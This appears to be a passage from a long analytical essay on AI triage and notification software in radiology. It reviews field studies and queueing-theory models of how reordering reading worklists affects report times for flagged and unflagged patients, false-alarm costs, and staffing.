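In January 2019, a hospital in Basel installed an electronic system for sending radiology results to the emergency department. In October, it added software to detect lung clots. Schmuelling, Franzeck and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning-based automated detection of pulmonary embolism on CT pulmonary angiograms*, used 1,808 chest CTs from April 2018 to June 2020 to compare the periods before and after each change. They measured how long it took to report the scan, get the result to the emergency department and give patients blood thinners, and how long patients stayed in the department. None of the four times fell significantly.

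Thompson and colleagues found a mean saving of seven minutes in report turnaround, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.911). Poor detection explains at most part of this result, because the software was reasonably accurate, with a sensitivity of 79.6% and a specificity of 95.0%.

This study matters more to the argument than its size suggests because it is the only Basel or Alabama study that appears to have tested active reordering. Its abstract describes the software as working together with "worklist prioritization". Some doubt remains about what the prioritization involved, because a hemorrhage tool that the same hospital introduced a month later only displayed an alert.

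Seyam and colleagues studied the hemorrhage tool, an Aidoc product that went live on November 1, 2019. It showed the flagged image in a window on the radiologist's workstation but did not reorder the reading list. The researchers compared the year before with the year after, covering 4,450 patients, and measured all times from the scan. Mean report turnaround time was 60 minutes before the tool and 63 minutes after (Yee, *Using AI to detect brain hemorrhage on CT improves ED workflow*).

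The average time until the radiologist told the emergency department about a bleed did fall, from 70 to 63 minutes overall and from 96 to 78 during working hours. Seyam's team read this as an improvement in workflow, but the confidence intervals for the overall times overlap widely (54 to 85 minutes before the tool, 55 to 71 after), so the tool may have made no difference.

The largest improvement was in patients without a bleed, whose average emergency department stay during working hours fell from 205 to 167 minutes. A negative result from the tool might have reassured doctors sooner, but the second year also included the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, which changed how emergency departments worked. The samples may also differ, because the keyword search used to find scans returned 1,433 patients for the first year and 3,017 for the second.

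### How much passive notification explains

Supporters can fairly answer most of this by pointing out that the software did not change the reading order in the Basel hemorrhage study or in the two Alabama studies with a known setup. In studies that compare the two approaches, passive notification saves much less time than active reordering. Seyam and colleagues make the same point about their own result. Supporters take these studies as evidence that a pop-up is a poor way to use a triage tool and that hospitals should let the software reorder the worklist.

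The use of a pop-up instead of automatic reordering does not fully explain Rothenberg's result. The pop-up shortened the wait before reading by about ten minutes, but part of that saving was lost during the reading itself, which automatic reordering would not prevent. Automatic reordering also produced no clear savings for emergency scans at Ginat's hospital or for stat and urgent scans in Dallas, even though the software moved exams up the list. Supporters cite these same studies for their gains on other patients, so it is hard to blame the null results on the software or how the hospital installed it.

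In 2025, Thompson and colleagues studied a Chicago hospital that put flagged exams ahead of all others. Turnaround for scans with a clot fell by 22 minutes during working hours, but only from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes on nights, weekends and holidays. The 2.8-minute difference was not significant (p = 0.345), though the confidence interval is wide enough to include a saving of nearly 17 minutes. Differences in how busy the reading room was can explain much of the gap between working hours and other times.

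In April 2026, Michelle Li of Yale University presented another null result, described in AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026). Li's team studied 484 emergency patients with the more dangerous kinds of lung clot, comparing those from 2017 to 2019 with those from 2020 to 2022, after Yale had introduced AI triage. Reports took just over an hour on average in both periods (p = 0.81). The notification was again passive, a pop-up message in the worklist, and doctors already treat such patients as urgent. Li suggested that the tools might help more in outpatient clinics and in hospitals with fewer staff, where reports already take longer.

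Supporters and critics both expect reordering to save a lot of time on routine scans in slow queues and little on emergency scans in fast queues. They disagree mainly about which patients should count when a hospital decides whether the tool is worth having.

### What a false alarm costs

The argument about extra work applies to both active and passive tools. *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) quotes Curtis Langlotz, a past president of the Radiological Society of North America who directs Stanford's center for AI in medical imaging. He said detection and triage algorithms "can slow radiology down" in some ways, because radiologists have to track down every detection and work out which ones are true.

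The best measurement of this problem comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, whose radiologists read emergency head CTs remotely for hospitals across the country. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (Del Gaizo, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) examined 61,704 scans from January 2023 to February 2024, after the program had adopted a hemorrhage tool from Avicenna.AI. Only 2.7% of the scans showed a bleed. With a sensitivity of 75.6% and a specificity of 92.1%, the tool correctly flagged 1,192 bleeds and raised 4,464 false alarms, so nearly four in five flags were wrong.

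Radiologists took an average of 9 minutes 40 seconds to read a scan that the tool had wrongly flagged for a bleed, compared with 8 minutes 38 seconds for an unflagged scan with no bleed. Across 4,464 false alarms, the 62-second difference comes to about 77 hours of reading over 14 months. Del Gaizo's team warned that such inefficiencies may outweigh the tool's benefits where volume is high and bleeds are rare.

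The 62 seconds probably overstate the time the flag itself adds. Del Gaizo and colleagues list image artifacts, old strokes, calcium deposits and the after-effects of surgery among the causes of false alarms. Scans with these features are harder to read, so radiologists would have spent longer on some of them even without the software. Even at face value, 77 hours is under 1% of the time the program's radiologists spent on the scans the tool analyzed.

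Many hospitals find bleeds in a larger share of head CTs than the veterans' program does. The table shows how the same tool would perform on 1,000 head CTs at different bleed rates, assuming that its sensitivity and specificity stay the same and each false alarm adds 62 seconds.

| Per 1,000 head CTs | 2.7% have a bleed | 10% have a bleed | 20% have a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 20 | 76 | 151 |
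| Bleeds missed | 7 | 24 | 49 |
| False alarms | 77 | 71 | 63 |
| Extra reading time | 79 minutes | 73 minutes | 65 minutes |

At 10% prevalence, about half of the flags are correct. The number of false alarms hardly changes between the columns, because most scans in every column have no bleed, but more patients can benefit at the higher prevalence. The extra reading time per correctly flagged bleed falls from almost four minutes at 2.7% to about one minute at 10%.

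The effect of 73 extra minutes of reading depends on how many people are waiting, because each extra minute delays every exam still in the queue by a minute. With four exams waiting each time, the 73 minutes would add 292 minutes to other patients' waits. If each of the 76 flagged bleeds gained 3.5 minutes, the gap between flagged and unflagged exams at O'Neill's practice, the total saved would be 266 minutes, roughly equal to the time added. A gain of 12 minutes each, as with the lung clots in Dallas, would save 912 minutes. A minute also matters more to someone with a bleed than to someone without one, so the tool may do more good than harm even when the time saved and the time added are about equal.

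Active reordering adds a second delay. Moving a falsely flagged exam ahead of four others makes each of them wait for its whole reading, 9 minutes 40 seconds, and not just for the extra minute. The four patients wait almost 39 minutes longer in total. The patient with the false alarm gets a report sooner but has no bleed to treat.

Some hospitals have found false alarms easy to handle. In Basel, about three in ten flags were wrong, but Seyam's team reported that radiologists recognized the false ones easily and that these did not disrupt their work. Many came from scars of earlier surgery or strokes. AuntMinnie's *Widget helps alleviate false-positive AI results for ICH* describes a hospital where the tool flagged 632 emergency head CTs outside overnight hours in 2024, 243 of them falsely. Radiologists there can view the flagged images in a small window without opening the full exam, so they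 can dismiss an obvious false alarm before it displaces another patient, although they still have to interrupt their reading of another scan to do so.

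## The case that reordering delays other urgent patients

A correct flag also delays other patients, because it moves one exam ahead of the rest without giving the radiologist more reading time. Critics of active reordering accept that most of the delayed patients can safely wait, since most scans show nothing urgent, but they worry about the delayed patients who do need urgent care.

Some urgent patients have the condition the tool looks for, but the tool misses it. In a first-in, first-out list, a radiologist reads an exam with a missed bleed when its turn comes. With active reordering, that exam waits behind every flagged exam, including false alarms and exams that arrive hours later. Other patients have an urgent condition that the tool wasn't built to find, so even a tool that makes no mistakes only lengthens their wait. A tool for lung clots, for example, doesn't check for a torn aorta.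 *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* notes that published AI triage methods have mostly covered a limited set of findings chosen in advance.

A hospital can easily overlook delays to other patients. Mastrianni and colleagues warn that an analysis may not detect these delays if it covers only the conditions a tool targets.

### A model with three kinds of stroke

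To estimate that delay, Mastrianni's group wrote multi-QuCAD, a program that simulates a reading list with several diseases and several AI triage tools. It runs each simulated exam through two versions of the same reading room and compares the waits. One version handles exams in order of arrival, without the tools, and the other uses the tools' flags.

The main example is a brain-imaging list with one radiologist, who needs 30 minutes per exam. CT angiograms, which show the blood vessels, make up 30% of the exams, and plain head CTs the other 70%. The researchers assumed this split because they found no published figures. Of the angiograms, 12.5% show a large vessel occlusion (a blocked major artery in the brain). Of the plain CTs, 21% show a subdural hemorrhage (bleeding just beneath the brain's tough outer covering) and 5.3% show a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding into the fluid-filled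 space around the brain).

For the demonstration, the researchers ranked occlusions as the most urgent, subarachnoid hemorrhages second and subdural hemorrhages third. They gave the reading room one tool for occlusions and another for subdural hemorrhages, but none for subarachnoid hemorrhages. Both tools have the average accuracy of FDA-cleared products, with sensitivities and specificities between 91% and 94%.

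Standard queueing formulas give the average waits below for these inputs, both with all flagged exams in one priority class and with suspected occlusions ranked first. The formulas assume that the radiologist is busy 80% of the time and finishes each exam before starting another.

| Average wait in minutes | Occlusion | Subdural | Subarachnoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Occlusion tool only | 33 | 126 | 126 |
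| Both tools, one priority class | 38 | 37 | 139 |
| Both tools, occlusions ranked first | 34 | 38 | 140 |

Patients with a subarachnoid hemorrhage wait about 20 minutes longer with both tools than with neither. Ranking the flags barely changes this delay, because it only reorders the flagged exams, and most subarachnoid cases are behind all of them. The two tools also put subdural cases ahead of subarachnoid ones, which reverses the researchers' order of urgency.

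The averages for the two targeted conditions also hide the longer waits for cases the tools miss. With both tools in one class, a flagged occlusion waits about 29 minutes, while a missed one waits about 147 minutes, 27 minutes longer than it would without the tools.

False positives sometimes help untargeted patients. The subdural tool analyzes every plain head CT, so it wrongly flags a few subarachnoid cases as subdural and moves them up. Mastrianni and colleagues found that if the tool gave enough false alarms, subarachnoid patients saved time on average instead of losing it. This happens once the tools flag subarachnoid cases more often than the average exam on the list, which with these inputs takes a false alarm rate of about 45%. At that rate, with all flags in one priority class, subdural patients still wait only about 38 minutes because the tool misses hardly any of them, but exams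 without a flag wait more than three hours. In a larger simulation with nine conditions and four tools, patients with one untargeted condition also gained a little time because two tools with many false alarms examined the same type of scan.

The 20-minute figure is probably too high for most hospitals. Waits in the model are proportional to reading time, so at ten minutes per exam the delay would be under seven minutes. The researchers modeled a single radiologist to estimate the largest likely savings and delays. The 21% rate for subdural hemorrhage also seems to be the share of scans with any bleed in the Alabama study by Savage's team. If so, the model flags too many exams.

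The choice of subarachnoid hemorrhage is also somewhat artificial. Commercial hemorrhage tools are generally designed to detect several types of bleeding, and the scans used to train the Aidoc tool that Ginat studied included subarachnoid hemorrhages. The subarachnoid patients in the model are best understood as representing patients with any urgent condition that no tool covers.

Mastrianni and colleagues acknowledge that no clinical data yet confirm their results for several tools. To check them, a hospital would need to identify every condition on its reading list and record when each exam arrived, when a radiologist opened it and when the report was finished. The FDA researchers have compared only the single-tool version with hospital data. The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* has nevertheless included multi-QuCAD since May 4, 2026, so that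 manufacturers and clinicians can estimate delays as well as time savings.

### How long a missed case can wait

*Smart chest X-ray worklist prioritization using artificial intelligence*, a 2020 simulation study from the university hospital in Hamburg, examined worst-case delays, which averages can hide. Baltruschat's team used 1,408 real exams to determine how quickly new X-rays arrived and were reported, and another 600 to estimate how common each finding was. They then simulated about a million chest X-rays over 11,000 days. An AI tool checked each X-ray for eight findings, and those with the most urgent suspected findings moved to the top of the worklist.

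The table gives turnaround times in minutes, from the creation of the X-ray to the finished report. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, congestion is a build-up of fluid in the lungs, and a pleural effusion is fluid around them.

| Finding | First-in, first-out: average / longest | Reordered: average / longest | Reordered with a maximum wait: average / longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 80.1 / 890 | 35.6 / 1,178 | 38.5 / 979 |
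| Congestion | 80.5 / 916 | 45.3 / 2,018 | 47.8 / 1,357 |
| Pleural effusion | 80.5 / 932 | 54.6 / 2,144 | 53.2 / 1,357 |
| Normal | 80.2 / 940 | 113.9 / 2,093 | 114.4 / 1,412 |

Reordering cut the average turnaround for a collapsed lung by more than half, but the longest turnaround rose from about 15 hours to almost 20. For a pleural effusion, the longest turnaround more than doubled, to almost 36 hours. The researchers attribute these long waits to false negatives, which the software sorted to the end of the list. At the chosen threshold, the software missed 18% of collapsed lungs and 29% of congestion cases. With perfect software, the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung would have been 5 hours and 20 minutes.

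When the researchers made the tool more sensitive, so that it missed only 5% of cases of each finding, the longest turnaround for a collapsed lung rose further, to 1,293 minutes. The tool now wrongly flagged 20% of X-rays without a collapsed lung, up from 5%, and even more for some other findings. Fewer patients ended up at the back of the list, but those who did had more false alarms ahead of them.

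The team's other remedy, a maximum waiting time, worked better. Once an X-ray had waited longer than a set limit, the software gave it the highest priority. For collapsed lungs, this cut the longest turnaround by more than three hours and added only about three minutes to the average. If a hospital sets the limit too short, every X-ray reaches the highest priority and the software no longer puts urgent ones first.

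The paper overstates this rule's effect when it describes the rule as solving the problem of false negatives. With the limit in place, the longest turnaround was still 10% above the first-in, first-out figure for a collapsed lung and 46% above it for an effusion. The tool might also miss more in real use. Its training images came mainly from outpatients, whereas most of the Hamburg patients were inpatients, and the researchers expected its accuracy to drop.

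However, the longest turnaround is a single case among roughly 38,000 simulated collapsed lungs, so it doesn't show how long a typical missed patient waits. If the tool's correctly flagged cases were read no sooner than a perfect tool's, the published averages imply a rough upper limit of an hour for the average missed case, which is still less than the 80 minutes under first-in, first-out. This is probably because many of these X-rays had a second finding that the tool did catch. A tool that looks for only one condition can't prioritize a missed patient based on a second finding.

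### Minutes gained and harm done

Supporters can answer the critics by citing Mastrianni and colleagues, who found in the FDA model that, when the only tool is for occlusions, the average occlusion patient always gains more time than the average subdural patient loses. In the example above, the gain is 87 minutes and the loss is six.

When a tool moves a few exams ahead of many, each flagged exam is read much sooner and each of the others slightly later. This is largely arithmetic, because reordering only shifts waiting from some exams to others. The flagged exams would be read just as much sooner if the tool picked them at random.

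The comparison also counts only minutes, and a minute of delay can harm one patient more than another. In 1,000 exams, there are about 38 occlusions and 147 subdural hemorrhages. In total, the occlusion tool saves the occlusion patients about 3,300 minutes and delays the subdural patients by about 850. A minute of delay would therefore have to do almost four times as much harm to a subdural patient as to an occlusion patient to cancel out the benefit. The researchers consider occlusions more urgent, so the supporters' reply is strong in this case.

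The subdural tool is a harder test because it helps the patients whom the researchers rank as least urgent. It causes about 14 of the 20 minutes of delay for subarachnoid patients. But it saves each subdural patient almost 90 minutes, and the model includes four times as many subdural patients as subarachnoid patients. A minute would have to matter about 25 times as much to a subarachnoid patient as to a subdural patient for the delay to outweigh the time saved.

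These sums assume that harm builds up evenly over time, which is often untrue. A patient whose bleeding suddenly restarts may suffer most of the harm within a few minutes, while a two-hour wait may not harm someone with a small, stable bleed. Some patients also wait much longer than the average. Critics therefore have a stronger case about very long waits, and about sudden deterioration in patients whose condition no tool covers, than about average delays.

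The harm to other patients also depends on how much of the list the tools flag. In the brain-imaging model, the two tools together flag 23% of all exams. At the Chicago hospital studied by Thompson and colleagues, scans with a lung clot made up only 0.3% of the exams read by the radiologists who covered those scans. At the manufacturer's stated accuracy, the embolism tool would flag about one exam in 200. The team's model predicted that patients with a clot would wait about 30 minutes less during working hours. Spread over all the other exams, the added delay would be well under a minute each. One tool on a long, mixed list is therefore unlikely to delay anyone much on average, but several tools on a short specialist list could.

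### What limits the delay in practice

Hospitals can keep the most urgent known cases ahead of scans flagged by the tool. *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2023) sets out the FDA's single-tool model, in which a scan that a doctor needs read immediately always comes first. In practice, Geisinger's software moved flagged routine scans into the stat group, while in Dallas flagged exams went ahead of even the stat ones.

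Radiologists can also decide for themselves when to read a flagged scan. Ginat notes that some may finish a stat case first, or put off the flagged scan if the bleed looks small or the flag seems wrong. In the FDA model, finishing the current exam before opening a flagged one reduces both the time saved and the delays by about a fifth.

Tools that cover several conditions leave fewer patients with a condition that no tool flags. RegDataLab's *QAS — Radiological Computer-Assisted Triage And Notification Software Class II* lists an Aidoc product, cleared on February 26, 2026, that covers collapsed lung, fluid around the heart, and other conditions. Each added condition helps the patients who have it but puts more flagged exams ahead of everyone else's. A maximum wait would protect patients at the back of the queue whatever their condition, but neither Ginat nor Sridharan and colleagues mention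 one in describing their hospitals' systems.

### What field studies report about unflagged cases

Mastrianni and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no earlier work measuring the delay to patients whom a tool moves down the worklist. The Hamburg simulation is an exception, but their statement is nearly true of research in real hospitals. Thompson and colleagues had records of 527,234 exams of many types, but compared turnaround before and after the tool only for scans that showed a clot. Ginat reported waits for 6,894 unflagged head CTs but had no figures from before the tool, so the study can't show whether such patients waited longer than before.

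The Dallas abstract is an exception. Its unflagged routine exams waited nine minutes longer than routine exams had before the tool, though the difference could be due to chance. In Singapore, where the software also drafted reports, turnaround times fell at every level of urgency. But Sridharan and colleagues caution that departments with fewer radiologists might leave normal and non-urgent X-rays for later, making those patients wait longer.

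The largest recent test is a randomized trial at five English hospital groups, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026). The trial switched prioritization on or off by day for X-rays requested by family doctors. The median time from X-ray to report was 34.1 hours on days with prioritization and 47 hours on days without. The slowest quarter of reports took more than 93.1 hours with prioritization and more than 99 hours without.

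These figures cover flagged and unflagged X-rays together, and they show no sign of a delay among the first three-quarters of reports. But reordering alone can't reduce the total waiting time. Either staff worked faster on days with prioritization, or the slowest quarter of X-rays waited longer, or flagged X-rays went ahead of X-rays from days without prioritization. The last explanation is plausible because the trial switched prioritization on or off by day, and reports often took two days or more. If so, part of the 13-hour difference comes from delaying the comparison group.

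*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* (Steel, Duncan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with staff and patients in Glasgow after the local health service began using AI to prioritize chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer. Two patients with cancer had a CT scan within a few days of their X-ray, while some with a normal X-ray waited several weeks for the result. The interviews can't show whether the tool lengthened those waits, since radiologists had a backlog before it arrived. But one radiologist reported finding several cancers that the tool had missed, and such X-rays could wait as long as normal ones.

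## How busy a reading room must be before reordering saves time

Similar tools saved about ten hours for some outpatients and nothing measurable for many emergency patients. Researchers at the FDA argue that much of this difference comes from the reading rooms rather than the software. The busier a room gets, the faster its queue grows with each increase in workload. If exams arrive at random, a lone radiologist who is busy half the time has an average of half an exam waiting, while one who is busy 95% of the time has 18.

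The researchers wrote QuCAD to predict how much time a single AI tool would save in a given reading room, and multi-QuCAD later extended the program. *Evaluation of CADt Devices Using Queueing Theory* (Samuelson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented an early version of the approach, and *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* (Thompson, Levine and colleagues, 2024) published the mathematics. According to the FDA's catalog entry, *QuCAD*, manufacturers can use the program to help show "effective triage", and hospitals can enter their own staffing and exam volumes.

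### The formulas for one radiologist

The simplest version has one radiologist, exams that arrive at random, and the same mean reading time for exams with and without the disease. Individual reading times vary widely around that mean (they follow an exponential distribution). Four quantities describe the room:

- m is the mean reading time.
- r is the traffic intensity, which for one radiologist is also the share of time spent reading.
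- q is the share of exams the tool flags.
- r1 is q times r, the traffic intensity from flagged exams alone.

Without a tool, a new exam finds r/(1 − r) exams ahead of it on average, counting the one on the radiologist's screen. Each needs another m minutes on average. This holds even for the half-read exam, because with exponential reading times the minutes already spent on an exam tell you nothing about how many are left. The first-in, first-out wait is therefore:

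m × r / (1 − r)

Now suppose the radiologist drops the current exam whenever a flagged one arrives and returns to it later. Unflagged exams can't hold up a flagged exam at all, so flagged exams wait only for each other. The same formula applies, with r1 in place of r:

m × r1 / (1 − r1)

Unflagged exams fare worse. When one arrives, the radiologist has to clear the work already in the room and then read the new exam, which together take m/(1 − r) minutes of reading. Meanwhile, later flagged exams take up a share r1 of the radiologist's time, which stretches those minutes by a factor of 1/(1 − r1). Subtracting the exam's own reading time leaves the wait:

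m / ((1 − r1)(1 − r)) − m

This wait includes any time the exam spends half-read while the radiologist deals with a flagged one.

### A worked example

Thompson and colleagues use a mean reading time of 10 minutes and a disease that appears in 10% of exams. Their tool has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages for 82 cleared products. In 1,000 exams, it flags 95 of the 100 with the disease and 99 of the 900 without it, so q, the share of exams flagged, is 19.4%.

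At a traffic intensity of 0.8, exams wait an average of 40 minutes without the tool. With it, flagged exams wait an average of 1.8 minutes and unflagged exams 49.2 minutes. The unflagged group includes the five diseased patients the tool missed. Diseased patients overall wait an average of 4.2 minutes (95% of 1.8 plus 5% of 49.2), and the five missed patients account for more than half of that.

The average wait across all exams is still 40 minutes (19.4% of 1.8 plus 80.6% of 49.2). Of every 1,000 exams, the 194 flagged ones each wait about 38 minutes less and the other 806 each wait about nine minutes more, so the total time saved and the total time added are both roughly 7,400 minutes.

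The table shows the same calculation for quieter and busier rooms. All times are averages in minutes, and the last column is for when the radiologist finishes the current exam before opening a flagged one.

| Traffic intensity | Everyone, no tool | Flagged | Unflagged | Diseased | Saved per diseased patient | Saved if the radiologist finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
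| 0.5 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 12.1 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 40.0 | 1.8 | 49.2 | 4.2 | 35.8 | 28.6 |
| 0.9 | 90.0 | 2.1 | 111.2 | 7.6 | 82.4 | 74.2 |

At 0.3, the same tool cuts the wait for diseased patients from 4.3 to 0.8 minutes. That is still an 80% reduction, but nobody is likely to notice a difference of three and a half minutes.

The table shows roughly where reordering starts to matter, though there is no sharp threshold. Diseased patients save ten minutes on average when the radiologist is busy about 55% of the time, or about 65% if the radiologist finishes the current exam first. Beyond that, small changes in workload have large effects, and going from 80% to 90% busy more than doubles the saving. With five-minute exams, every saving would be half as large.

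The text of the published paper, like that of the 2023 preprint by Thompson and colleagues, gives the saving as about two minutes at an intensity of 0.3 and about an hour at 0.8. But the model's formulas give 3.4 and 35.8 minutes, and a figure caption in both versions also gives roughly 36 minutes at 0.8. The saving would reach an hour at an intensity of about 0.87.

### What the example leaves out

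QuCAD models radiologists as always interrupting their reading for a flagged exam. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that some prefer to finish the current exam first, and that this assumption gives the tool its largest possible benefit. If the radiologist finishes first, a flagged exam waits m × r/(1 − r1), which is 9.5 minutes at an intensity of 0.8. The average wait for diseased patients rises from 4.2 to 11.4 minutes.

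If the radiologist finishes the current exam before opening a flagged one, the saving is r times what it would be with an interruption. That reduces the saving by a fifth when r is 0.8 but by 70% when r is 0.3, because in a quiet room the exam being read is often the only one ahead of the flagged exam. The preprint by Mastrianni and colleagues also shows the two savings converging in busy rooms. Its general formula for ranked groups is the right one for checking the 9.5 minutes there, because the shorter formula it prints for a radiologist who finishes first is actually the formula for interruptions.

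Two other simplifications increase the estimated saving. Two radiologists who share one list have a shorter queue than one working alone, even if each is just as busy, because whoever finishes first takes the next exam. At an intensity of 0.8, the average wait without a tool would be about 18 minutes instead of 40. Waits are also shorter when reading times vary less. If every exam took exactly ten minutes, the average wait with one radiologist would be 20 minutes.

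Thompson and colleagues found that the time saved hardly changed when up to half of all exams were emergencies that a doctor had to read before everything else. But the tool doesn't help those patients, so the saving applies only to patients on the ordinary list. If most patients with a bleed already skip the queue because someone phones the reading room, the average saving applies only to the few who don't.

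The tool probably saves less time if radiologists read faster when the list is long. The researchers expect little effect from this too, because it happens with and without the tool. But flagged exams wait very little in any case, so nearly all of the saving comes from the length of the ordinary queue, which faster reading shortens.

### Why flagging nobody or everybody saves nothing

The saving for diseased patients can also be written as a product:

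(sensitivity − q) × (unflagged wait − flagged wait)

In the example, this is (0.95 − 0.194) × (49.2 − 1.8), or 35.8 minutes. The first factor measures how much better the tool finds diseased patients than random selection would. Sensitivity and q are both zero if the tool flags nobody, and both one if it flags everybody, which puts the list back in order of arrival. Diseased patients save no time in either case, or when the tool flags exams at random.

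Between these extremes, false alarms reduce the saving surprisingly little. A tool with 99% sensitivity and only 50% specificity would flag more than half the list, yet diseased patients would still save about 31 minutes. The wait for unflagged patients would rise to 79 minutes, but a manufacturer who chose a threshold only by the time saved for the target disease would hardly notice that increase.

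Flagging every exam a tool checks can still save time if the tool checks only some of the exams on the list. At the Chicago hospital, scans for suspected embolism made up about 2% of the exams that the same radiologists read. Putting all of these scans first, without any software, would have cut the wait to almost nothing for every patient with a clot, including those the tool missed, and would have added about a minute for everyone else.

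Many hospitals already do something like this when they label such scans stat. Within the model, an AI tool therefore adds most where the type of scan and the doctor's label don't already identify the right patients, such as with incidental clots or on a specialist list of mostly head CTs.

### The Chicago test

Thompson and colleagues compared QuCAD's predictions with turnaround times at the University of Chicago, where an Aidoc tool moved exams with suspected lung clots ahead of all others. The *Journal of the American College of Radiology* published the study on September 29, 2025, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage software significantly reduces radiology report turnaround times, with a caveat*. The study covers 11,252 chest CTs from January 2018 to April 2022, spanning 23 months before the tool was introduced and 29 months after.

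The researchers estimated the workload from the image archive. An exam arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours and every 3.19 minutes at other times, and the average reading time was just over six minutes. The archive couldn't show how many people were reading at any moment. The department estimated three or four, so the researchers ran the model with two to five readers and compared the results for three readers with the hospital's data.

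With three readers, these inputs imply a traffic intensity of about 0.95 during working hours and 0.64 at other times. For patients with a clot, QuCAD predicted average savings of 29.6 minutes during working hours and 2.1 minutes at other times. The observed savings were 22.2 minutes (95% confidence interval 5.9 to 38.6) and 2.8 minutes (−11.1 to 16.7), and only the working-hours saving was statistically significant. During working hours, the slowest 2.5% of reports on scans with a clot took more than 425 minutes before the tool was introduced and more than 199 minutes afterwards.

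Both predictions fall inside the observed ranges, but those ranges are so wide that many other predictions would too. The argument rests mainly on the contrast between busy and quiet hours, which isn't firmly established either. The savings in busy and quiet hours differ by 19 minutes, and the published intervals imply a range of about −2 to 41 minutes for that difference.

The predicted saving also depends heavily on the number of readers. With four readers during working hours, it would be close to zero, below the observed range. With two readers outside working hours, and exams arriving slightly less often than they did, it would be nearly an hour. Assuming three readers fits the data in both periods, but nobody recorded how many were actually working.

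The model also predicts the savings more accurately than the turnaround times. The table compares the observed means, in minutes, with those from standard queueing formulas, using three readers and the hospital's inputs.

| Scans with a clot | Observed, before | Observed, after | Calculated, before | Calculated, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 | 46.7 | 48 | 15 |
| Other times | 44.8 | 42.0 | 14 | 12 |

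Real reports took about 30 minutes longer than calculated in three of the four cells and 21 minutes longer in the other. Something outside the model, perhaps image transfers, radiologists' other duties or uneven staffing, seems to add about half an hour. A constant delay cancels out when you subtract one period from the other, so the predicted savings can still be about right. But the extra time also means that the queue accounted for only part of the delay in Chicago, and reordering could not remove the rest. In the model, a radiologist opens a flagged exam almost at once, but scans with a clot still waited about 35 minutes on average during working hours after the hospital adopted the tool.

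The 5,327 exams excluded because the recorded end of the scan came after the report add to the uncertainty. These exclusions probably removed quick reports more often than slow ones, because a late entry produces an impossible time only if the report is already finished. Thompson and colleagues argue that the exclusions hardly affect the savings because they applied the same rule to both periods. But if the tool sped up reports on clots, the rule would have excluded more of them after the tool was introduced, and the study would understate the gain.

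The periods differed in other ways too. The second included the first two years of the coronavirus pandemic. The share of inpatients rose from 59.8% to 65.5%, and the share of scans showing a clot rose from 13.3% to 16.2%.

### Hiring another radiologist instead

At the Chicago arrival rate, three readers can only just keep up. Exams arrived every 2.17 minutes on average during working hours, and the readers would fall steadily behind if exams arrived more often than every 2.06 minutes. A fourth reader would lower the traffic intensity from 0.95 to 0.71 and, by the standard formulas, cut the average wait for all exams from about 35 minutes to between two and three minutes. The tool's benefit would then disappear because there would be almost no queue to reorder.

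Similarly, in the one-radiologist example at an intensity of 0.8, adding a second radiologist would cut everyone's average wait from 40 minutes to 1.9. With the tool, flagged exams wait about that long, and diseased patients wait 4.2 minutes on average. The second radiologist would also help patients whose disease the tool misses or doesn't look for, and nobody would wait longer. But each radiologist would be reading only 40% of the time, and few hospitals would pay for that.

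Many hospitals couldn't hire the extra radiologist even if they had the money. In Britain's National Health Service, CT scanning grew by 8.4% in 2024 while the service was 30% short of radiologists, according to *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings*. In the one-radiologist example, 8.4% more exams would raise the average wait from 40 to 65 minutes. A triage tool would protect most patients with its target disease from the longer wait, but the average wait would still be 65 minutes.

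A large time saving from a triage tool can therefore be a sign that a hospital has too few radiologists for its workload. The tool may still be worth buying, particularly if the shortage will last for years. But a hospital that measures only the time saved for flagged patients could credit the software and overlook the shortage. Smaller changes, such as moving a shift from a quiet period to a busy one, can also help a great deal when a reading room is near capacity.

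### How well the queue explains the field results

The formulas explain the most consistent finding in the field studies, that routine exams gain far more from flagging than urgent ones do. Stat and routine labels divide a list the same way flags do. Suppose half of the exams in the ten-minute example are stat and are read before the rest. At an intensity of 0.8, stat exams then wait about seven minutes and routine exams about 73. A flag can therefore save at most about seven minutes for a stat patient but more than an hour for a routine patient. This matches the pattern at Ginat's hospital and in Dallas, and it means that flagging may save emergency patients little time even in a busy department.

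Queue length also helps explain why good studies can disagree. Thompson and colleagues point out that large academic centers, which are best placed to publish such studies, often have more radiologists or already sort exams in other ways. If so, the published results may understate the benefit to small, short-staffed hospitals.

A long queue doesn't guarantee that reordering will save time. In the Alabama hemorrhage study, the pop-up saved no time even though reports were slow. QuCAD can't reproduce that result because it assumes that radiologists read every flagged exam first.

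Traffic intensity doesn't explain the largest gain either; the backlog of unread scans at Topff's cancer center is a more natural explanation. The median wait there for a report on an incidental clot was more than five days. A lone radiologist reading ten-minute exams would have to be busy about 99.9% of the time for the mean wait to be that long.

The theory is also easy to fit to results after the fact. A difference of one reader can change the predicted saving from two minutes to an hour, so almost any field result fits some plausible staffing level. To test the theory properly, a hospital would have to record arrivals, reading times and the number of radiologists at work, and publish a prediction before switching the tool on. The Chicago study was retrospective, and the FDA catalog cites no other comparison of QuCAD with hospital data.

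## Whether a faster report changes treatment and outcomes

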